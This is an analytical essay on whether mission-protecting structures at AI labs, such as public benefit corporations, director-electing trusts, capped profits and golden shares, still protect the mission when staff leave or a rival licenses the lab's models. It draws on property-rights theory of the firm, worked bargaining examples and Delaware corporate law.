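# Can Mission-Protecting Corporate Structures Survive Talent Extraction and Licensing Deals?

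## What mission-protecting structures control and what can leave a company

A mission-protecting structure is a legal arrangement meant to stop a company's owners or managers from abandoning its stated purpose. These structures matter in artificial intelligence (AI) because two leading developers have adopted them while raising large sums from investors. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, commits to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

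Mission-protecting structures determine who sits on a company's board, what the board may consider, and who collects the profit. But much of an AI developer's value lies in a fairly small group of researchers, who can resign, and in technology that another company can license. A rival can therefore obtain most of what makes the company important without acquiring the company or changing its mission and safeguards. Whether the safeguards still achieve anything after that depends on what they control.

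### The chain of authority

Stockholders elect a corporation's directors, the board chooses and supervises the chief executive, and the chief executive hires and manages the staff. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. Anthropic points out, in the post that introduced its own governance arrangements, that only stockholders may elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in stock. These powers and pay practices push directors toward the stockholders' financial interests, whatever the directors privately think of the mission.

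The bottom link of the chain differs from the others. A chief executive can instruct employees and dismiss them, but cannot make them stay.

The charter, or certificate of incorporation, sets out the company's purpose, its classes of stock and who votes on what. Delaware law requires it to include certain provisions. Many of the optional provisions, as Open Casebook explains, concern the governance rights of stockholders and directors, and founders have wide freedom in drafting them. That freedom makes mission protection possible, because founders can use the charter (or, in a partnership, the partners' agreement) to give certain people the power to put the mission above investors' wishes. Those people are the company's mission guardians if investors did not choose them.

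### Four structures and the decisions they control

A **public benefit corporation** (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The directors still decide how to strike that balance, and stockholders elect them as in any other company, so the form creates no separate guardians of the mission. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that every person of sound judgment would reject. Only stockholders, not the intended beneficiaries, can sue to enforce the duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In practice, the duty allows directors to favor the mission more than it requires them to,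 but that permission has some legal force. In July 2026 a Delaware judge held that courts may not review a PBC's sale by asking whether its directors sought the highest price, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

A **director-electing trust** takes the choice of some or all directors away from investors. The company issues trustees a special class of stock that carries the right to elect and remove a set number of directors. The trustees do not themselves decide whether to release a model or sign a contract. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main example in AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share offering, says the trust's stock elects a majority of the board, has no vote on most other matters and earns nothing. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure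 borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a single share the co-founders hold together will carry 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. A trust may also come with a kill switch, a rule that lets a large enough majority of stockholders remove the trustees or end their powers. Anthropic announced its trust with "failsafe" provisions of this type, reasoning that a new design is rarely right the first time.

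A **capped-profit company** limits its investors' returns to a fixed multiple of what they put in and passes anything above that to a nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) introduced the term for the subsidiary it created that year and set the multiple for its first investors at 100, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The cap limits returns without governing how the business is run, and it leaves the ordinary profit motive in place until returns come near the limit. The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI no longer uses the cap. Since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, investors have held conventional stock in a PBC, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the PBC's directors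 and can replace them at any time.

A **golden share** has little or no economic value but gives its holder a veto over specified decisions. The British government made golden shares familiar in the 1980s, when it privatized state companies but kept the power to block certain later changes. Purpose Economy, which promotes these shares as a way to protect a company's purpose, describes a version in which the people responsible for the business hold 99% of the control rights and no economic rights. An independent nonprofit holds the remaining 1% and can veto any action or change to the company's articles that would affect the protected principles. The German search engine Ecosia has this arrangement. The holder of a golden share can block decisions but cannot initiate them, so it cannot appoint a chief executive or hire staff. The scope of the veto depends on how it is drafted, and a veto over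 the sale of the company may not cover a license.

Companies can combine these devices, as Anthropic did when it added a trust to a PBC. The combination still operates through the company's board and stockholder votes. None of the four devices gives a guardian any authority over a researcher who has resigned.

### What an AI lab owns and what it does not

*The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) treats a company as the product of its assets, its people and its legal structure. A mission-protecting structure is part of the legal structure. It gives firm control over the assets, because the company owns them or has contractual rights to them, and whoever controls the board can decide to sell, license or withhold them.

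An AI lab's most distinctive asset is its model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. The company also has its code, training data, contracts with customers and suppliers, and computing capacity, owned or rented. All of this stays with the company when an employee leaves, at least at first, but the contracts may not last as long as the rest. *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit* (Siegel Singh, 2026) recounts that after Meta took a large stake in the data-labeling company Scale AI in 2025 and hired away some of its leaders, Google and OpenAI ended their business with Scale because they worried about their proprietary information reaching a competitor.

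The lab does not own its researchers' skill. It keeps what they have recorded in code and documentation, but much of what they know is not written down, such as which training runs failed and why, which shortcuts are safe, and what to try next. In *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, Fridman (2026) locates the core of an AI startup's value in this "unwritten knowledge", a phrase she takes from an antitrust order concerning a food distributor. She notes that American regulators have counted such knowledge among the assets a company can be made to sell, but that no order requiring such a sale has defined the employees themselves as assets.

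A company also does not own its researchers' loyalty to a leader. When Mustafa Suleyman left the chatbot startup Inflection AI for Microsoft in 2024, nearly all of its roughly seventy employees went with him. Such loyalty weakens a board's authority, because directors with the legal right to dismiss a chief executive may still hesitate if the staff would leave too. OpenAI's board faced this problem in November 2023.

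How much a company's people matter relative to its assets is debatable. Fridman bases her case on the scarcity of researchers who have worked on the most advanced systems and on what companies will pay for them. Meta offered some OpenAI researchers packages of up to $100 million, according to Tech Brew's *Windsurf drama shows how poaching is a new norm for AI deals*. Such offers are good evidence that rivals value these researchers highly, but weaker evidence that a lab cannot recover from losing them. Computing power also matters. OpenAI cited its need for billions of dollars' worth as a main reason for taking investors' money in 2019. A team that leaves without model weights or machines has to find both elsewhere, which limits the places worth going. But this offers a lab little protection against the richest technology companies, which already have the machines and, as Hutchinson shows,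 have been the buyers in the best-known deals.

### How people and technology leave without a sale

The most ordinary route is for staff to resign one by one. The board has nothing to approve, and the company receives no payment. Fridman thinks that a startup with rich investors, many users and an experienced team can normally survive even a founder's departure. In Hutchinson's view, a startup loses its most valuable resource when a top engineer defects, and its prospects are far worse without her. Both can be right, for companies of different sizes. This route is awkward for a mission guardian because a lab can lose most of its safety researchers over two years without a single event that calls for a vote.

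A rival may instead hire a whole team at once. The team brings its working habits and knowledge that no single member has in full. Its former company still has the weights and the code, but it may have too few people who can improve them, and it has had no time to train replacements. Here too, the company is not a party to the transaction, because the rival makes its offers to individuals. The rival gains no right to use the technology they worked on.

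In a **license-and-hire deal**, the buyer licenses the company's technology as well as hiring its key staff, but does not buy the company. The law firm Foley & Lardner uses the term in *Lehot Shares Insights on AI Startup Acqui-Hiring* (2026), while the press prefers "reverse acquihire". In an ordinary acquihire, a large company buys a small one mainly for its engineers and acquires the legal entity along with them. In the reverse form, as Fridman describes it, the founders and engineers resign together, the larger company hires them immediately, and it pays what remains of the startup for a license. In its deal with Inflection, which followed this pattern, Microsoft paid $620 million for the license and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

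Hutchinson gives a legal explanation for why a buyer that mainly wants the people would also pay for a license. The fee compensates investors who might otherwise sue the founders and directors for abandoning them, and it lets the board present the whole deal as a genuine commercial agreement. Buyers have also acted so far as though this arrangement lets them avoid the delay of a merger review. The license matters for mission protection because somebody with authority to act for the company has to agree to it, whereas employees can resign without anyone's consent. The decision to grant a license is therefore one point at which a guardian might have a say.

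The license is usually **nonexclusive**, so the company keeps its weights and code and can still use them, sell access to them, or license them to others. Hutchinson doubts that this freedom is worth much once the founding engineers have gone, which seems reasonable for a product that has to improve every few months to keep its customers. But the remaining company can still have value. When Google hired the leaders of the coding startup Windsurf in 2025 and took a nonexclusive license, another startup, Cognition, agreed within days to buy what was left.

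Because weights and code can be copied, a company that licenses them nonexclusively to a rival still has them and loses only the power to withhold them from that rival. But a researcher who joins the rival stops working for the company.

### What would count as survival

This suggests asking, after a company's staff or technology has moved, whether anyone bound by the mission still controls the people and technology that matter. A person is bound when somebody else can enforce the obligation. Researchers may bring sincere convictions about safety to a new employer, and those convictions may shape what they build there, but the employer can overrule them. A PBC's directors are bound rather lightly, since only their stockholders can take them to court. Nothing in the Delaware Code's rules on public benefit corporations extends the balancing duty to an ordinary corporation that hires a PBC's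 staff or licenses its models.

"Survival" also needs defining, because three separate things can survive. The legal form survives if the charter remains on file, the trustees keep their seats and the veto share still exists. The company survives as a working business if it still has staff, customers and a product. The mission's influence on the technology survives if people answerable to the mission can still decide how researchers develop the models and who may use them.

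Inflection survived as a legal entity and, under new management, shifted to selling its technology to businesses. Microsoft took control of the founders' original project, a consumer chatbot.

A mission can also outlast its company. OpenAI said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if investors received nothing, to avoid a race that would make it hard to put safety first. Such a merger could end the company and still serve its purpose, provided that the combined organization was bound by the same mission. A guardian who treats the company's survival as the goal may therefore fail to protect the mission. A trust that still elects the company's directors after its staff and technology have gone has nothing left to govern through them.

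## What economic theory predicts when the staff can leave

Economists have long asked what the owners of a company control, given that they cannot own its workers. The main body of work on this, the property-rights theory of the firm, began with the question of why one company would buy another instead of signing a contract with it, which is unrelated to missions.

### Control of assets and control of people

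No contract covers every possibility. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, give the example of a publisher that orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and then finds it could sell more. If the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one. Grossman and Hart call the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open the residual right of control, and they equate ownership with it. They treat a firm as the set of assets it owns. In a corporation, the shareholders hold the residual right as a group and delegate it to the board.

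A charter can reassign all or part of the right to control an asset, for example through a golden share or a trust that elects directors. A profit cap does not reassign control, because it limits only the claim on the asset's profits, which is a separate right.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership of an asset as the power to exclude other people from it. This power gives the owner indirect influence over people, because employees tend to serve whoever can exclude them from the assets they need. In their example, a yacht's chef could learn a new cuisine at a personal cost of 100, and the skill would make a cruise worth 240 to one rich customer. The skill is useless off the yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the customer. He expects a third of the 240, or 80, so he does not learn. If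 the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and the chef has to bargain only with the customer. He then expects half, or 120, so he learns.

An owner has this authority over workers only while they need the owner's assets. A chef who could cook as profitably on any other boat would have little reason to please the owner of this one. Hart and Moore doubt that a boss could have any authority in a firm with no assets apart from its people, because buying such a firm would not give the buyer control of the workers' skills "in the absence of slavery". A lab's charter can determine who controls its model weights, but it cannot determine where its researchers work.

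The same model implies that control should go to the people who are indispensable to production or whose effort matters most, and that someone who is dispensable and invests nothing should have none. By that standard, a lab's leading researchers should own it and its trustees should have no power. But the model includes only the value to the parties in the bargain, and mission guardians exist to protect people outside it. It is therefore a weak argument against having guardians, but a good reason to expect trouble, because a mission-protecting structure gives formal control to people with little bargaining power of their own.

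In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Rajan and Zingales argue that a firm has a source of power other than ownership: it can regulate who has access to its critical resources, some of which are people. In *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, they explain that colleagues and clients who grow used to working with a talented person become less productive without him, which ties them to him rather than to the company.

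Their example is the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi, and *In Search of New Foundations* (Zingales, 2000) describes the case more fully. In 1994 the chairman, Maurice Saatchi, proposed a generous package of stock options for himself. American fund managers held 30% of the shares, which had done badly for years, and the shareholders voted the package down. Saatchi left, several senior executives followed, and their new agency soon captured some of the old one's most important accounts. The shareholders had used their legal powers properly, but the result badly damaged the company they owned. One case chosen to illustrate a theory cannot show how often this happens. Rajan and Zingales argue that the directors should have paid attention much earlier to who reported to whom and who saw which clients, so that people depended on the agency. A mission guardian whose only power is to choose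 directors can influence such decisions only indirectly.

### A bargaining example

Suppose a lab is worth 100 with its research staff and 20 without them. If all the staff moved to a rival with no license to the lab's technology, they would be worth 40 there. The lab and its staff are therefore worth a total of 60 if they separate and 100 if they stay together, so staying together creates a surplus of 40.

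*Appropriability, Investment Incentives and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm* (de Meza and Lockwood, 2003) sets out a standard rule for dividing such a surplus, in which each side gets what it would have if talks failed, plus half the surplus. Here, if talks failed, each side would have its **outside option**, which is what it would get by walking away. The staff therefore get 40 + 20 = 60, and the company gets 20 + 20 = 40.

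Now suppose the rival already holds a license. The staff could continue their work there almost at once, so they are worth 70 to the rival. The surplus from staying falls to 100 − 20 − 70 = 10, and the staff now get 75 and the company 25. The license has shifted 15 from the company to its staff, even though nobody has left and the lab is still worth 100. A board that thought the license cost the company nothing, because it was only selling a copy, would charge too little for it.

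More generally, let *V* be the lab's value with its staff, *C* the company's value without them, and *S* the staff's value at the rival. The staff get (*V* − *C* + *S*)/2 and the company gets (*V* + *C* − *S*)/2. For each extra point the staff could earn elsewhere, half a point moves from the company to them. The charter does not appear in either formula, so a trustee and a venture capitalist who cared only about the company's value would get the same 25.

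The staff can take their share in forms other than money, such as a different chief executive, an earlier release date or a looser safety rule. Guardians who grant these give up some of what they were appointed to protect. While *S* stays below 80 in this example, the two sides can reach a bargain that keeps the staff, so the theory predicts concessions rather than departures. Above 80, the two sides are worth more apart, and the theory predicts that the staff will leave. A lab that has kept its whole team may therefore still have conceded a lot to do so.

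De Meza and Lockwood think a different rule is often more realistic, because taking another job usually ends the negotiation. Under their "outside-option principle", the sides split the whole 100 equally unless one of them could get more than half by leaving, in which case that side gets exactly what leaving would bring. The license therefore changes the split from 50 each to 70 for the staff and 30 for the company. De Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, had already shown that the choice of rule can reverse the theory's conclusion about who should own which assets, but the license raises the staff's share under either rule. Under the outside-option principle, however, an offer worth no more than half has no effect, so a rival at which the staff were worth 45 would not change the split.

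### Guardians who care what happens elsewhere

An investor whose researchers leave loses money but doesn't have to worry about what they build next. Guardians whose mission is to benefit humanity do, because if they refuse to give in to staff, the same people may do the same work at a company with no guardians.

Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, study bargaining between parties who care about a result whether or not they help produce it. In their example, a government can improve a school at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to an education charity, which cannot carry it out alone. If the government owns the school, it will finish the work once it has invested, whether or not the charity pays. The charity therefore has no reason to pay, and the government will not spend 2 to gain 1. If the charity owns the school,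 it cannot finish without the government's help, so the two split the total benefit of 6 equally. The government's 3 covers its cost, so it invests. The charity keeps 3 of a possible 5 because an owner who cares about a result but cannot produce it alone has to pay those whose help it needs.

Besley and Ghatak count this as a merit of ownership by the party that cares most, because the payment gets the work done. The same result supports putting guardians in charge of a lab, but it also suggests that they will bargain badly.

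Their model concerns a benefit, but a harm that continues after talks fail should work similarly. Suppose the guardians would give up 30 to stop the staff from doing the same work at the unguarded rival. A walkout is then worth 20 − 30 = −10 to them. Even with no license, the surplus from agreement rises to 100 − 40 + 10 = 70, so the staff get 75 and the guardians 25. The guardians' concern about what happens outside the company reduces their share by as much as licensing the rival did in the first example, and greater concern would reduce it further. If the rival has the license as well, the staff get 90 and the guardians 10.

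Those protecting the mission will concede only so much, because once the lab behaves as badly as its rival, losing staff to that rival does the mission no further harm. The limit depends on how the rival behaves, whatever the charter requires.

Guardians may still have reasons to hold firm. Grossman and Hart model a single deal, but a board expects to face its staff again, and giving in once invites the next threat. A guardian who worries mainly that development is too fast might accept a walkout that set the work back a year. Staff also have less leverage if the mission covers only the company's own conduct, though the guardians could then fulfill their duty while the harm happens elsewhere.

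### Where the assumptions fail

The example assumes that the staff act together, that the rival has computing capacity for them, that the technology transfers quickly, and that the staff do not share the mission. The table shows how the invented figures change when some of these assumptions fail, and when AI does most of the research. In every case, the lab with its staff is worth 100 and the surplus is split equally.

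| Situation | Company without staff | Staff at rival | Surplus | Staff get | Company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival has no license | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Rival has a license | 20 | 70 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| Rival lacks computing capacity | 20 | 10 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| Most of the staff's work stays behind | 50 | 40 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Staff would pay 20 to avoid the rival | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
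| AI does most of the research | 60 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 70 |

**Acting together.** Suppose ten equally valuable researchers bargain separately, and each is worth 4 at the unlicensed rival. The other nine can cover much of the work of any one who leaves, so the lab loses only 6 when one goes. Each researcher then gets 4 plus half of the remaining 2, or 5, for a total of 50 instead of 60. With a license, each is worth 7 at the rival, more than the lab loses by letting one go, so the first few will leave and the lab will not match their offers. The lab then loses staff without a confrontation, which would require a leader whom the others will follow and a buyer willing to take them all. Rajan and Zingales point to delayed vesting, under which employees earn their shares only by staying, as one way to keep people at a company. It works less well if a buyer compensates them for the shares they forfeit.

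**Computing capacity.** Rajan and Zingales observed in the early 2000s that easy finance had weakened owners, because a breakaway team could raise money and buy equipment like its old employer's. The machines for advanced AI cost too much for most such teams, so whoever can exclude researchers from them has power over the researchers, like the owner of the yacht in Hart and Moore's example. If a lab rents its machines from the company bidding for its staff, the bidder holds that power and can offer the researchers both jobs and the machines they need.

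*Nature of Human Capital, Technology and Ownership of Public Goods* (Halonen-Akatwijuka, 2010) distinguishes how badly a company needs someone from how much of that person's work stays behind. A lab can raise its own value without the staff by recording its methods thoroughly. Rajan and Zingales note that where a firm innovates very fast, the technology that leavers take may be obsolete before they have rebuilt their organization. A license removes much of that delay. Ideas also spread without a license. Zingales cites Amar Bhide's finding that 71% of the companies on a list of fast-growing young American firms had founders who replicated or modified an idea from a previous job. The list contains only successes, so it doesn't show how many imitators failed.

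Researchers who would dislike working at a company that isn't bound by the mission lose something by moving, which strengthens their current company's position. They may also threaten to leave unless the company keeps to its mission, and that threat could protect the mission against investors better than a legal duty that only stockholders can enforce. But if researchers believe the chief executive serves the mission better than the board does, they will use the same threat against the board.

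### What automated research would change

Rajan (2012), in *The Corporation in Finance*, offers the closest theory of what happens to staff when AI does more of the research. A founder first builds something distinctive with people who are hard to replace. To repay outside financiers, the company must then standardize its operations so that its key people, including the founder, become replaceable. Henry Ford's factories, for example, used interchangeable parts, so the assembly line no longer needed artisans to rework badly finished ones and could run with moderately skilled workers.

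AI that does research should weaken researchers' bargaining power in the same way. The company would keep more of its value if they left, and the rival would need them less. In the table's last row, the staff's share falls to 30. The charter becomes more important because more of the lab's value lies in assets that a board controls.

Those assets include the model that does the research. A rival that licensed the model would get the ability to do the research as well as its results, so licensing would become a greater danger to the mission than resignations. The shift might be uneven, because the few people who know how to direct the automated work could be harder to replace than the larger staff was, and a small group can act together more easily. The owner of the computing capacity would also gain bargaining power.

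Rajan expects outside financiers to benefit when staff are easier to replace. In a lab with a mission-protecting structure, the benefit would go to whoever controls the board, whether that is the mission's guardians or investors. If investors controlled it, researchers who objected could no longer achieve much by threatening to leave.

### What the cases could confirm or refute

If the theory is right, guardians who face a united staff and a single well-equipped buyer will give way on the disputed decision but keep their legal powers, and most of the staff will stay. The closest test is OpenAI in November 2023, when the staff threatened to move to Microsoft. If a board stood by its decision despite such an offer and still kept its researchers, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

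If the claim about assets is right, a company that loses its team in a license-and-hire deal should keep only the value of what its people had already recorded or built, such as a finished product with customers. If such companies regularly went on to develop leading technology with new staff, researchers would be easier to replace than the example assumes. A company should also get worse terms from its staff when a rival already holds a license to its technology.

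The argument about guardians who care about outcomes is harder to test, because no two companies differ only in their guardians' goals. Foundation-owned companies outside AI offer a rough comparison. If the argument is right, guardians whose purpose concerns how their own company behaves should hold out longer against a threatened walkout than guardians who fear what the departing staff would do elsewhere.

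Departures are evidence of the staff's motives. Researchers who share the mission would be expected to leave when their lab weakens it, even if they had to accept less pay. If they leave only for better offers, the lab cannot count on their convictions to hold its board to the mission.

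## When Delaware law gives anyone a vote over a license or a departure

Delaware's corporate statute gives stockholders a vote on a short list of major events, such as mergers, and leaves almost everything else to the board. Stockholders therefore vote on a license or a departure only if it counts as one of those events. Mission guardians have a say only through their own stock, the directors they choose, or a veto they hold.

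### What a PBC's directors owe

PBC directors must balance three interests, but the Delaware Code neither ranks them nor sets a minimum weight for any. Section 365 would protect a board that licensed its best model to a rival with weaker safety practices if the directors had studied what the rival would do with the model, had nothing personal to gain, and had a plausible reason, such as needing the fee to pay for safety research. It would equally protect a board that refused the license.

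Only disinterested directors get this protection. In a license-and-hire deal, founders may sit on the board that approves the license while they negotiate their own jobs with the buyer. Under Section 365, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, but a job offer from the other side is a much clearer conflict. Boards usually leave the decision to the other directors. Since 2025, Delaware's rules on conflicts of interest have generally shielded such a deal if a majority of the disinterested directors approve it in good faith, knowing the material facts. Guardians who choose those directors have some leverage, because the founders and the buyer will want the directors' votes.

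A stockholder who proved that a board had ignored the mission might still collect no damages. Delaware companies may exempt their directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. In a PBC, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the three interests is not considered disloyal or in bad faith for the purposes of that exemption, unless the charter provides otherwise. A court could still order the board to act or to stop, but the staff might already work for the buyer by the time a judge heard the case.

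### Who finds out and who can sue

At least once every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must include the objectives the board has set, the standards it has chosen to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the results. The board need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless the charter or bylaws require this. A lab that lost its safety team just after one statement could go two years without having to account for the loss under these rules. Even then, the board could choose standards that don't cover staffing.

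*The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns most of Patagonia, a clothing company that is itself a PBC. He worries that the form leaves boards and managers to report on themselves, and that a company can use it to look virtuous while operating as usual.

Stockholders in a private company need a 2% stake to enforce the balance in court. If the company is worth $100 billion and has one class of stock, that stake is worth $2 billion. After a listing, $2 million worth of shares is enough, so going public lets far more holders sue but also exposes the company to more pressure for profit.

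The threshold depends on the number of shares held, regardless of their voting power. Trustees with a few special shares might elect most of a board and still own far less than 2% of the stock, and shares that never trade have no obvious market value. Such trustees could replace directors who neglected the mission but might be unable to sue them. The holder of a golden share could go to court to enforce its veto, but probably not to enforce the balancing duty. By Latsonas's figures, the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's stock, so it does not have this problem.

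Latsonas also suggests that Delaware's attorney general could sue if OpenAI strayed from its stated duty to humanity. That is doubtful for a suit to enforce the balancing duty, because Section 367 bars plaintiffs without the required shares from bringing one and makes no exception for public officials. The attorney general, who negotiated with OpenAI before the 2025 restructuring, has firmer authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a charity.

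No Delaware decision is known to have enforced the balancing duty against a board, and Latsonas wrote in August 2026 that the state's courts had not yet defined what the balance requires. We can infer little from the lack of enforcement about how a judge would treat a flagrant case, because the duty is easy to meet, few people can sue, and the public benefit corporation (PBC) has rarely been tested at large companies. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the listed PBCs are all much smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic, and names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems.

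### Leaving the form

A company can also stop being a PBC. Until 2020, Delaware required the holders of two-thirds of the voting stock to approve a company's becoming or ceasing to be one, according to the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019). The legislature repealed both requirements, so the ordinary rule for charter amendments now applies. The board must propose the change, and the holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it. Mission-minded investors who want to keep a company a PBC therefore need half the votes, up from 34% under the old rule, unless the charter requires a larger majority to approve the change.

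Because the board has to propose the amendment, a trust or foundation that chooses most of the directors can still prevent it. Without such a trust or foundation, the incumbent directors and a bare majority of stockholders can together end the company's PBC status, either by amendment or by merging it into a conventional company.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left the form quietly. It started in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada. In August 2025 CNBC reported, from state records, that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, at a time when Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its own mission. Since Nevada law governed the change, Delaware's lower threshold had nothing to do with it. The case does illustrate a weakness that the two states share: the people a benefit corporation is supposed to serve have no vote on whether it remains one, and in xAI's case the public took more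 than a year to find out.

### When a sale of assets needs a vote

Section 271, in the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, is the provision that comes closest to covering a license. Before a company sells, leases or exchanges all or "substantially all" of its assets, including goodwill, the board must decide on the deal and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it at a meeting with at least 20 days' notice. The board may abandon the sale even after stockholders approve it, so directors chosen by guardians can stop it at any point before a contract binds the company, and stockholders cannot force them to sell.

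Most of the litigation has been over the words "substantially all." In *Gimbel v. Signal* (1974), a conglomerate that had begun in the oil business sold its oil subsidiary for $480 million. The subsidiary accounted for 26% of the conglomerate's assets, 41% of its net worth and about 15% of its revenue and earnings. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, held that stockholders must vote when the assets are "quantitatively vital" to the company and the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. The oil business did not meet that test, so the board could sell it without a stockholder vote.

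In *Katz v. Bregman* (1981), however, the court stopped Plant Industries from selling a Canadian steel-drum subsidiary until stockholders could vote. The subsidiary held 51% of the company's assets and brought in about 45% of its revenue and 52% of its pre-tax operating income. The court based its decision partly on the company's plan to move into plastic drums, a sharp break with the business that had succeeded. Selling half of a company's assets could evidently count as selling "substantially all" of them if the sale changed what the company did.

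In *Hollinger* (2004) the court moved back toward the statute's wording. A newspaper group was selling London's *Daily Telegraph*, which accounted for about half its revenue and somewhat more than half its value. The controlling stockholder, Conrad Black's holding company, demanded a vote that it could have used to block the sale. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine refused because "substantially all" means "essentially everything" and the group would still own a profitable newspaper business in Chicago. He also read the part of the *Gimbel* test about a company's purpose in economic terms, so he considered whether the sale would leave stockholders with a very different investment and gave no weight to the *Telegraph*'s prestige.

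That reading offers a mission little protection, because a license could defeat the public benefit in a PBC's charter without much changing its investors' prospects. A stockholder might argue that "purpose" should carry more weight when the law requires a company to name one, but no court is known to have decided the point.

Delaware's supreme court has held that even an insolvent company must get its stockholders' approval before selling substantially all its assets, as the law firm Stradley Ronon explains in *Shareholder Approval Is Required Under Delaware Law*. A company whose founders have just left would likewise need its stockholders' approval to sell what remained.

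Since 2023, section 272 has made an exception for collateral. It requires no stockholder vote when a lender seizes assets that secure a loan, or when the board sells those assets to pay the lender and they are worth no more than the debt this removes. A charter provision adopted since August 2023 that requires stockholders' consent to asset sales does not cover these transactions unless it expressly includes them. A lab that borrowed against its model weights could therefore lose them to a creditor even if the holder of a golden share had a general veto over asset sales.

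### Applying the tests to a nonexclusive license

The invented lab described earlier is worth 100 with its staff and 20 without them. It licenses its models nonexclusively to a rival on the day its founders and researchers leave for that rival. Its stockholders now own a company worth 20, plus the license fee. Economically, they have lost more of the business than the stockholders in *Katz* were about to lose. Whether they were entitled to a vote depends on three unsettled points.

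Section 271 does not mention licenses. A license resembles a lease in that the owner lets someone else use the property for a fee, but a tenant can normally exclude the landlord, while a nonexclusive licensee cannot exclude the owner. Federal copyright law similarly treats an exclusive license as a transfer of ownership and expressly excludes nonexclusive licenses from that definition. Delaware courts need not follow copyright law, but its definition suggests that a company disposes of more when it grants exclusive rights to all its technology than when it keeps using and licensing that technology itself.

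It is also unclear which losses a court would count. The lab still has its weights, code and machines. Most of the 80 it lost came from employees leaving, and the lab never owned its employees. A stockholder could reply that section 271 covers goodwill, and that accountants include the value of a trained workforce in goodwill when one company buys another. But if the employees resigned and signed their own contracts, the lab has not sold its goodwill to anyone.

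The outcome may depend on whether a judge treats the license and the hiring as one transaction. If the buyer would not have paid for the license without the team, treating the two separately looks artificial. Delaware judges sometimes combine the steps of a single plan, but they also have a long tradition of respecting the form that a company's lawyers choose. In *Hariton v. Arco Electronics* (1963), the state supreme court let a company sell its assets for the buyer's stock, distribute the stock and dissolve, even though the result was the same as a merger, which would have given stockholders more rights.

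Under current law, a board can probably grant a nonexclusive license without a vote, even as the founders leave. The argument for a vote is strongest when the fee approaches or exceeds the value of the whole company and the remaining business has to change what it does.

### The duty to seek value in an ordinary corporation

Stockholders without a vote can still sue directors for breaching their duties. In an ordinary corporation, those duties limit how far a board may favor a mission, as *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) showed. Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, charged for few listings and described itself as a community service. When eBay, which owned 28.4% of Craigslist, launched a competing site, Craigslist's two controlling stockholders adopted defenses to keep eBay from ever gaining control, partly to preserve their approach after their deaths. Although their mission was sincere and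 they held a majority of the stock, the court struck down their main defense, a plan to dilute any holder who bought too many shares. It held that directors of a for-profit corporation may not adopt a policy openly aimed at something other than the corporation's value to stockholders.

The ruling leaves boards wide discretion over ordinary business decisions, where judges rarely question a plausible commercial reason. A lab organized as a conventional corporation could refuse to license its models to a rival by arguing that the license would make its staff easier to poach. In the bargaining example, such a license shifted 15 points of value from the company to its staff. A board that wanted to refuse for safety reasons could therefore also make a financial case for refusing.

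A board has less discretion when it sells the company. In *Revlon* (1986), a cosmetics company facing an unwelcome bid from the financier Ronald Perelman agreed to a deal with a friendlier buyer, partly to protect holders of its notes. Delaware's supreme court held that once a sale or break-up was inevitable, the directors had to get stockholders the best price and could not favor other groups at stockholders' expense. In an ABC News report, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives Twitter as a later example. He says Musk's offer was so far above the advisers' valuation of the company that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate.

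PBC status changes both rules. Unlike Craigslist's directors, a PBC's directors may openly pursue the public benefit in its charter. They may also turn down the highest bidder, because the July 2026 ruling held that the sale of a PBC is not subject to *Revlon* review. That helps a board that wants to protect its mission, but it also removes a threat that might deter a board from agreeing to a bad license-and-hire deal. Stockholders can no longer argue simply that the directors failed to seek the best price. They would have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, were uninformed, or made an indefensible decision.

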